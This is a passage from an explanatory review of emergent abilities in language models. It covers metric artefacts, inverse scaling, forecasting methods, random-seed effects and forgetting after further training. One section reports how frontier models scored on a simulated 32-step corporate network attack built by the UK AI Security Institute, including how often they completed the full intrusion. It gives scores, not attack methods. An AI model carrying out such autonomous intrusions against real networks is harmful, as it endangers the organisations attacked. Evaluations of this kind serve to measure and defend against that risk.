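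A constructed task gives clearer evidence that some jumps in ability are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric wouldn't enable a model with too few layers to solve it. It is much less clear whether everyday language tasks have such hard limits. Wei and colleagues had suggested a similar intuition, that a problem requiring many steps in sequence might need a model with about as many layers, but a model that writes out its reasoning can spread the steps over many tokens and partly avoid the limit. Later sections describe other evidence that some jumps are real, from repeated training runs and from measurements taken during training.

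The most important reply for planning is that a smooth curve drawn afterwards isn't a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues knew which tasks to examine because larger models had already succeeded at them. Wei replies that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics on small models could be used to predict when an all-or-nothing score would rise sharply. This prediction is hard even if the token probabilities follow a perfect trend, because small errors in the forecast grow with the length of the answer. For a 100-token answer, a predicted accuracy of 0.98 per token means 13% of answers will be fully right, and 0.99 means 37%. The blog post adds that even an exact forecast of a new model's loss may not reveal which new tasks it will solve, since researchers often can't break a task into its component steps until they have solved it.

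### Tasks that get worse with size

The metric objection assumes that models improve smoothly on the tokens of the answer, but on some tasks larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. Entrants had to submit a dataset, explain why it mattered, and show how the GPT-3 models scored on it. The organisers then tested the entries on other models with up to 280 billion parameters and identified eleven tasks that showed inverse scaling.

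In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and Tay (2022) repeated the tests with PaLM, whose largest version had used five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, it fell up to a certain size and then rose, and on the remaining one it simply improved. A curve counted as U-shaped can still end lower than it began, so the largest model isn't always the best on those tasks.

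They suggest that such tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a prompt says that π now stands for 462 and asks for its first digit. A very small model guesses, while a large one can follow the new definition and answers 4. A medium-sized model scores worst because, unlike the small one, it has learned that π begins with 3, and it confidently gives that answer.

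If this is right, a new ability can lower a model's score, and a falling trend can be a poor guide to how the next model will score. Wei considers these U-shaped curves some of the best evidence for emergence, and doubts that a different metric would make them look smooth or predictable. He has a good case, because as the medium-sized model assigns more probability to the wrong answer, its loss on the right one rises, so a continuous metric would also show the decline and recovery.

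### Steps and finished attacks in 2026

One test of recent models provides both graded and all-or-nothing scores for the same runs. The test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has 32 steps, from the first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it.

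The newer model was 38% better when measured by steps completed, and it was also the first model to show that it could finish an attack. Both are correct descriptions of the same ten attempts, but a company whose network is at risk will care more about the finished attacks.

As a rough check based on the ten-token example, suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies a 95.3% success rate per step, and about 22% of attempts should finish. An average of 22 steps implies 97.6% per step, and about 46% should finish. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview finished three, so both did worse than the calculation predicts. Ten attempts are too few to rule out equal difficulty, but it's more likely that some steps are harder than others and that models get stuck at particular ones. A forecaster would then need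 to know which steps those are, which the average number of steps doesn't show.

By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also reached an average of about 22 steps, according to The Decoder, and had finished 3 of 10 attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both results match those of Mythos Preview in April. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. The difference between 3 and 6 isn't strong evidence of improvement on its own, because two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing an attack would differ by at least three attacks in about a quarter of 10-attack comparisons.

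Progress on graded measures also surprised the people tracking it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* follows the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and the institute couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

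Mathematics shows a similar contrast over a longer period. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That rate is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. Over nearly the same period, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

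The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. The first set had 50 problems. The second had 43, and Epoch AI published it in June 2026 after correcting errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can account for only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors that made them impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the old set would be only about 9% on the problems without errors.

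A rise this steep doesn't require a sudden change in the models. If the best model's odds of solving such a problem had grown by about 60% every month, the score would have gone from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, gaining less than 3 points in the first month and about 12 points a month in the middle of the period. Two scores aren't enough to prove that progress was that even, but the index can rise steadily while the score on one hard test leaps.

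### Size is seldom the only difference

These 2026 comparisons order models by release date. Between releases, developers change the data, the training method, the post-training and the amount of computing a model may use on each problem, as well as the model's size. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the token limit also affects which model seems to have the ability.

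Results from 2022 already suggested that the model size at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the task. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while PaLM did better with 62 billion parameters and less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from a change in how it splits numbers into tokens. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because doing so would have cost too much.

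Training methods also reduced the model size needed for other abilities. In one early study, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only once models reached 68 billion. Soon after, another team got a similar benefit at 11 billion with a different kind of transformer.

Models in the same family may differ in more than size. All the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens and all the PaLM models on 780 billion, but the amount varied among the LaMDA models. The 29-billion-parameter model, which was still near chance at arithmetic, had trained on 132 billion tokens, while the 69-billion-parameter model, whose score rose sharply, had trained on 292 billion. The extra data could have contributed as much to the jump as the extra parameters.

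The Decoder describes the later of the two Mythos Preview versions as a newer checkpoint, which would normally mean more training with no change in size. In April the earlier version couldn't finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. In May the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

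## Forecasting a new ability, and the part chance plays

A real forecast of an ability must be recorded before the model finishes training. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model writes a Python function and automatic tests check it. OpenAI used only information from before the training run, extrapolating from smaller models that had each used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

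The method relied on an approximate regularity:

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The constants α and k come from fitting the formula to the smaller models.

The logarithm shows improvements that an ordinary score would miss. Suppose k is about 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. If a small model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the pass rate rises to 10% with ten times the compute, 32% with a hundred times and 56% with a thousand times. The small model will probably fail every time in ten attempts, but in a thousand it will succeed about ten times, which is enough to place it on the curve.

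OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one with a published graph. OpenAI says the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

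This is good evidence that a developer can forecast some abilities across a thousandfold increase in training compute. But it is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret. The forecast also covered only problems that small models could already solve occasionally. It left out the problems they always failed, which is where a new ability would show up.

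The same report gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### A threshold in the loss

Even when small models never succeed at a task, their pretraining loss may show how far they are from gaining the ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on twelve datasets, using checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart.

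On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the MMLU and C-Eval exams, the GSM8K school mathematics problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. The results for the three sizes lay along a single curve. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

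Du and colleagues suspect that the four late tasks are harder than the others. The answer format doesn't explain the difference, because RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, is presented to the model in much the same way as MMLU, yet scores on it rose from the beginning.

They also noticed that the Brier score, one of the continuous metrics they used to check that the threshold was real, can mislead. It improved a little even before the loss reached 2.2, but until then the models did no better than 0.75. A model can get that score without reading the question by giving each of four options a probability of 25% (0.75² for the right option plus three times 0.25² for the wrong ones).

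A fixed threshold in the loss would help to explain why abilities appear at such different model sizes. According to the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 9 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, while one trained on 3 trillion tokens needs only about 0.8 billion. (Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so these sizes only illustrate the principle and don't apply to Du's models.)

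A developer who knows that the threshold for an ability is 2.2 can work out how much computing it will take to get there. But Du and colleagues found that figure by looking at models that had already passed it. If every existing model is at chance on some task, the threshold could be just ahead, a long way off, or nonexistent.

### Bringing the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find such a threshold from below. If researchers fine-tune a weak model on examples of a task, it begins to beat chance at a higher loss than it would need if they only prompted it. More examples move that point further towards weak models. Snell and colleagues measured the shift for several amounts of fine-tuning data and then worked backwards to almost none, using two formulas:

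score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A, k, α and C are constants to fit. For the final prediction, D is instead the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA family, which had made almost no progress on four tasks, and compared the predictions with the family's 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which had learned all four. Every predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, in units of loss.

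To find out how early the method would have worked, the researchers removed the better checkpoints and fitted it again. It could still locate the threshold for MMLU using only models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass that threshold. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions. One GSM8K forecast in the middle of the series narrowly missed.

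Snell and colleagues tested their forecasts on known results and could check which version of the formula worked best on the same four tasks, so the reported accuracy may somewhat overstate how well the method would predict new results. They also point out that their reach of two to four times is far short of OpenAI's thousandfold. OpenAI had an easier problem, though, because its models already succeeded sometimes.

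Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters got 0.04% of the problems right, and the 70-billion-parameter model got 0.16%. The researchers predicted that models trained on the same data would start to make progress at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion, so nobody can check the prediction.

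For large models, a forecast that is off by 0.1 in loss could be wrong about the necessary size by a factor of two or more. In the APPS forecast, the predicted threshold was only 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would take a model more than four times the size.

### The trouble with wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores have been hard to forecast, even though they look like the easiest. Early in the debate over metrics, Rylan Schaeffer argued that smoother metrics made apparent jumps disappear. A year later, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that smoother metrics weren't enough to make scores predictable. They examined five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through every step of the scoring.

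Scoring begins with the probability the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a school science test, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. The next step divides the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options. After that, only 40% of the questions still had such a high correlation. The last step, which marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability, weakened the relationship further. Much of the predictability is therefore lost before any all-or-nothing scoring.

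The cause is the probability the model assigns to the wrong options. For example, on a question with two options, a small model might give the right one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the remaining 97% going to other text. A larger model that has learned what sort of answer belongs there might give them 20% and 30%. The right answer is then ten times as likely, but the score falls from full marks to zero.

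Something like this happens in real models. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but the probabilities of wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these differences, because the score on each question depends on whether a particular wrong option becomes more probable than the right one.

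The Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, so it has the same weakness. Its curve may be hard to extend even if it has no jump. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

### Forecasts made in advance

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) starts from test scores instead of compute. It reduces public models' results on standard benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability, then fits an S-shaped curve that links those measures to performance on a harder task. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this method predicts performance better than compute or parameter count does, and works on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had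 listed as emergent.

The researchers published the method's curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against models released since, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held. This is a proper test, since nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that didn't exist yet. But the curves predict a model's performance on one task from its scores on other benchmarks, so to use them before training, a developer would first have to forecast those scores.

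In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used models' release dates to predict their ratings in head-to-head comparisons by human judges, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. In February 2025 they made predictions for agents, which are models combined with software that lets them take actions. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 a simple agent would solve 54% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and a state-of-the-art agent 87%. The two predictions differ by 33 points, so a forecast has to specify how hard people will try to elicit the ability as well as how good the model will be.

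Researchers still disagree about whether a simple formula can make these forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a power law in training compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. That is close to the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4. The fixed ratio may partly explain why the pattern was cleaner than in the survey by Lourie and colleagues, where most tasks didn't follow a smooth trend.

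*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes the opposite view, that no simple family of curves can describe all tasks, because some improve, some level off and some get worse. The researchers trained a neural network on public checkpoints to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But a low average can hide a missed jump, since errors of 1.4 points on 65 tasks and 40 points on the last one would also average 1.99.

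### Two hundred runs at every size

Most of these forecasts assume that a model's size and training data determine what it will be able to do. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues tested that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They trained the same small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed.

The main task was addition. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, which the models could add only if they had learned a general method. To make this possible, the researchers labelled each digit's position and had the models write the answer backwards, so that each carry was available when the model needed it. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12, and trained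 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed.

At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters. Some models could add most of the longer numbers and others almost none, although their training differed only in the random seed. As the models got bigger, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs that got more than 20% right and the average score among those runs also rose more gradually for the most part.

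A simplified example shows how one run per size can turn gradual odds into an apparent threshold. Suppose that a successful run always scores 80% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success rises steadily over six model sizes:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 5% |
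| 4 | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 6 (largest) | 95% | 76% | 80% |

Someone who trains one model of each size sees a score of either 5% or 80% for each model, but not the odds of getting either. About 55% of the time, the six scores form a single clean jump. That jump comes between sizes 3 and 4 in only 21% of all attempts, so two careful researchers could easily publish different thresholds. In nearly all the attempts without a single clean jump, at least one model scores lower than a smaller one.

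Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their data. On a second task, counting from one number to another, the results for seed 93 rose abruptly as model size increased, while those for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws and neither seed is special.

### Checking the two clusters

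The metric objection also applies to the addition test, because it gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Scores can't go below zero or above 100%, so runs that differ only moderately in skill may cluster near those two limits. The researchers therefore also measured the loss on each token of an answer, took the largest of these losses, and averaged that figure over all the test sums.

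The largest loss is a better measure here than the average. Suppose a model is almost certain of 39 digits of an answer but gives the correct fortieth digit a probability of only 1%. The model will nearly always get the sum wrong, yet its average loss is only about 0.12, while its largest loss is 4.6. The largest loss also changes smoothly when the token probabilities do, and it has no upper limit, so failed runs don't cluster at a maximum value.

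The addition runs still formed two clusters on this measure, which is strong evidence that the split is real. The failed runs on the counting task were more spread out, so the separation was less clear.

The one real threshold came at three layers, or two attention heads per layer, where highly successful addition runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. The most common score jumped only in larger models. Someone who did only one run per size would probably see just that second jump and conclude that the task needs a bigger model than it does.

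This partly supports both sides of the argument about emergence. There is a minimum size, and the difference between success and failure isn't an artefact of scoring. But between that size and the size at which nearly every run succeeds, the outcome depends on chance.

Luck can also make bigger models look worse. On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose again as the researchers made the networks wider, although scores among the successful runs improved throughout. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Wei, Kim and Tay proposed a different explanation for U-shaped curves, based on distractor tasks.

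### From toy networks to language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They reset the weights to random numbers in the final attention layer and in the output head, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. Then they trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, using 80 different random resets for each mixture.

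When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero on the exam. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25% or better at 10%, but they split into two clusters when the share was below 10%, in a smaller set of 20 runs per mixture.

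The copies' losses on the exam questions were also split. By a statistical test, a single cluster would look this divided by chance less than 1 time in 1,000. The copies' ordinary training losses formed one smooth cluster, so a developer watching only those would not have known which copies had learned to take the exam.

These results are weaker evidence about how large models acquire abilities than the addition experiment is about small ones. All 80 copies inherited everything below the final attention layer from a single pretraining run, including most of the model's knowledge. They differed only in how they recovered from the same kind of damage, and none of the mixtures restored the original model's full score. We can't tell from these results how much 80 separately pretrained models would have differed.

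The ability was also modest. Guessing would score about 25%, so a model near zero is failing to give an answer in the required form rather than choosing badly. As the researchers acknowledge, the two clusters therefore partly reflect whether a copy had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. The comparison between model sizes is further weakened because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice.

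In a third experiment, the researchers trained the models from scratch, which avoids the problem of inherited weights. The models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the question examples. One moves the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the second rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

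The training text also included statements for the model to copy, and the researchers varied how many of them hinted at the correct rule. When 90% did, three-layer models scored around 70% on the sentences that tell the rules apart, with no clear split between high and low scorers. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. Those that scored zero had learned a different rule, which gave the right answer to every question they had seen in training. Even when all the copied statements pointed to the correct rule, models trained from some random seeds learned the wrong one.

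Some evidence also comes from language models fully pretrained with different seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared at different points in different runs, generally earlier in larger models, and its appearance coincided with changes in what the attention heads drew on. All of these models are very small by current standards.

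### What a forecaster can do about luck

If chance matters in this way, a forecast should give both the probability that a training run produces the ability and the score the model will reach if it does. Estimating that probability takes many runs. If each run has a one-in-four chance of success, ten runs will all fail about 6% of the time, so ten failures don't show that a model of that size can't learn the task. Developers can't afford ten runs at the largest model sizes.

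The successful forecasts suggest that chance matters more in some cases than in others. Du's three main models had different sizes and starting weights, but they began to do better than guessing at about the same loss on all four late tasks. That would be unlikely if chance strongly affected when they learned those tasks. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, a single run, was also accurate.

One possible reason is that these tests average over many separate skills. Suppose a benchmark depends on 100 skills and a model has an independent 40% chance of learning each one. Nobody could predict which skills it would learn, but the total would fall between 30 and 50 about 95% of the time. Averaging doesn't help predict whether the next model will have one narrow ability, such as finishing a particular kind of attack.

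## Testing the same model before and after further training

Studying how abilities arise can take hundreds of training runs. Lost abilities take less computation to study because developers of open models often publish the weights from before and after a stage of training.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 such before-and-after pairs of models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. It uses 12 public benchmarks, split into nearly 100 smaller tests and sorted into groups such as logic, language and science. Most of the questions are multiple choice. The version presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 adds six sets of mathematics problems without answer options.

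### Counting the answers that change

Most earlier studies of forgetting compared a model's average score before and after training. Harmon and colleagues instead compare its answers to each question. A question that goes from right to wrong counts as forgetting, and one that goes from wrong to right counts as backward transfer. The average shows only the difference between the two:

accuracy after = accuracy before − forgetting + backward transfer

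If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after further training, it may have forgotten the answers to anywhere from 0 to 30 of them. Whether this forgetting matters depends on the test. Harmon and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal for knowledge, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

A model's average score can stay nearly the same after further training even when the questions it can answer change. The developers of OpenThinker3, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, trained it from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5. After an adjustment for guessing, the model knew the answers to 62.1% of the questions before this training and 62.8% after. It lost the ability to answer 8.4% of the questions and gained the ability to answer another 9.7%.

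### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some answers on a multiple-choice test change by luck. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either gets a question right without guessing or picks at random among k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. Random guesses fail k − 1 times for each success on average, so a model with accuracy a gets about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. With four options, a model that scores 80% gets 20% wrong and an estimated 6.7% right by luck, which leaves 73.3% right without guessing.

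For a question to go from right to wrong by chance, the model must guess it correctly before training and get it wrong afterwards. If these two events are independent, the share of such questions is

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after. The researchers subtract this from the raw forgetting rate and count any negative result as zero. They subtract the same amount from backward transfer, because exchanging "before" and "after" in the formula doesn't change its value.

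Suppose a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with a raw forgetting rate of 10%. The formula subtracts 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, so the adjusted rate is 8%. Both versions of the paper use this example but give the result as "about 6%", which is probably a slip in the illustration.

A more serious problem is that the correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model is no more likely to answer a question wrongly after training if its earlier correct answer was a guess, which gives a 30% chance in the example. But if the model had to guess before, it will often have to guess again, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time.

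If training changes nothing, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest afresh on each test, with a 25% chance of being right, scores 70% both times. Guessing alone moves 7.5% of the questions from right to wrong (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75). The formula subtracts only 3%, so the unchanged model appears to have forgotten the answers to 4.5% of the questions.

Real models guess less randomly than this, since they often prefer the same wrong option each time. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives a rough idea of the error, because its last round of training seems to have changed it very little. Its adjusted figures were still 1.3% for forgetting and 1.4% for backward transfer, so differences of a point or two in these results mean little. But on a four-option test, guessing of this kind can't leave an error of more than about 4.7% after the correction, so it can't explain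 the largest losses. The researchers also ran every test at least three times, and counting only answers on which two runs agreed gave much the same pattern.

### Losses and gains by stage of training

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it affects fewer than 10% of questions, moderate up to 20% and high above that. The table gives their adjusted figures for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

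| Further training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama | 9.3% | 15.4% |
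| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| The same, much more data | OpenThinker | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| The same, much more data, on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7% | 6.7% |

Some developers specialise a base model by continuing its pretraining on text from one field. A model specialised in code this way had losses spread fairly evenly across subjects. A model specialised in mathematics lost more, including 20% of the questions in a "liberal arts" group that covers history, law and philosophy, where it gained only 1.6%.

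Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to do what a user asks, had a more lopsided effect. On multiple-choice mathematics, Qwen2.5 Instruct lost 4.2% of the questions and gained 19%. The largest losses were in the "culture" and "knowledge" groups, where Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 25.3% and 20.6% of the questions, respectively.

Those names make the losses sound broader than they are. The culture group consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge group contains two sets of MMLU questions, but also tests of reading comprehension and counting objects. The same Llama model lost only 7.6% in the liberal arts group, which draws on 19 MMLU subjects.

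Part of the culture loss may come from a change in the prompts. Base models received a few worked examples with each question, because they need to see the format, while instruction-tuned models received only instructions. These pairs therefore differed in their prompts as well as their weights, and a few examples could easily help a model work out what counts as a good film recommendation in that test. The s1.1 models received the same kind of prompt as their starting points, and their culture losses were smaller, at 12.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

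Reasoning training teaches a model to write long solutions before answering. It produced the largest gains in the study when applied to a base model. The Llama model in the table learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and went from solving 3.7% of the open-ended mathematics problems to 52.4%. Overall, it forgot roughly as much as the instruction-tuned Llama. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to better instruction-following, so these gains can't all count as new mathematical ability.

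The two effects are easier to separate when the starting model has already had instruction tuning. Training such models to reason on small sets of worked solutions changed little outside mathematics. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, went from 33% to 64% on the open-ended problems and forgot only 2.6% of questions overall. So a large gain in one ability can come without large losses elsewhere.

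With more data, the results varied so much that the researchers found no single explanation. OpenThinker2, which has 32 billion parameters, forgot 2.9%. OpenMath2, with 8 billion, forgot 28.8%, more than half of what its starting model had known. (The study lists OpenMath2 among models trained from instruction-tuned ones, but its starting scores match those of the Llama base model, so a change of prompt may have added to its losses.)

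Among the released models, those trained on a broad mixture of tasks tended to forget less than those trained only on code or mathematics. There was no systematic difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, although *Retaining by Doing* found less forgetting with reinforcement learning when it compared the two directly. Neither pattern in the released models is strong evidence about causes, because their developers also used different starting models, amounts of data and training settings.

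### Right answers in the wrong form

Some of the apparent forgetting occurred because models didn't give their answers in the format the test required. When the options were numbers, Nemotron Code Reasoning sometimes answered with the number instead of its letter. Other answers were inside Python code. A model might store the correct answer in a variable and then print the variable, and the scoring program couldn't find it. GPT-4's apparent decline at programming in 2023 had a similar cause.

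When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder with instructions meant for chat models, it seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Such a model may reply to a question about a US president, for example, and then continue with a block of code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed most of the apparent loss.

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math had one of the highest forgetting rates, at 21.4%. The researchers read its answers and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Because of its design, they had also limited its answers to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 for most other models.

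In the later version of the study, a second language model judged whether the answers were correct. This scoring made the mathematics model less of an outlier but left the general trends unchanged. The overall rates in the tables are the same for these models in both versions, so the tables probably don't include the new scoring.

Another result suggests that some base models could do more than the test showed. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math solved 10.3% of the open-ended mathematics problems, compared with 12.8% for the general model it came from. Extra training on mathematics is unlikely to have made the model worse at it, and the same base model reached 60% after reasoning training. So even in a careful comparison of two sets of weights, a change in how a model answers can look like a change in what it can do.

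The failures still matter, because a program that expects a single letter will break if the model returns a page of code. But answering in the wrong format is a different loss from forgetting the answer, and a developer would repair it differently.

### Whether larger models forget more

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that forgetting got worse as models grew from about 1 to 7 billion parameters. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, supervised fine-tuning reduced subject knowledge and reasoning, and MMLU scores fell by about 10%. By contrast, Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) had found that larger pretrained networks resisted forgetting better, though the networks they tested had only up to about 100 million parameters and were mostly image models.

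One possible explanation for Luo's result is that larger models had more to lose. A model that scores no better than chance can't forget any answers, and some 7-billion-parameter models of that period were still near chance on MMLU. If a small model has learned 8% of the answers and a large one 40%, and each forgets a quarter of them, the small model loses 2 points and the large one 10.

We can check this on newer models because Harmon and colleagues' tables give the share of questions each model knew before training. The next table shows the questions each model lost as a share of those it had known, and the questions it gained as a share of those it hadn't.

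| Model size | Code pretraining: lost | Share of known answers lost | Instruction tuning: lost | Share of known answers lost | Instruction tuning: gained | Share of unknown answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8% | 13% | 8.5% | 17% | 10.5% | 21% |
| 7 billion | 7.6% | 13% | 8.2% | 14% | 11.0% | 27% |
| 14 billion | 8.0% | 11% | 8.0% | 11% | 8.9% | 29% |
| 32 billion | 6.4% | 9% | 6.7% | 9% | 8.2% | 30% |

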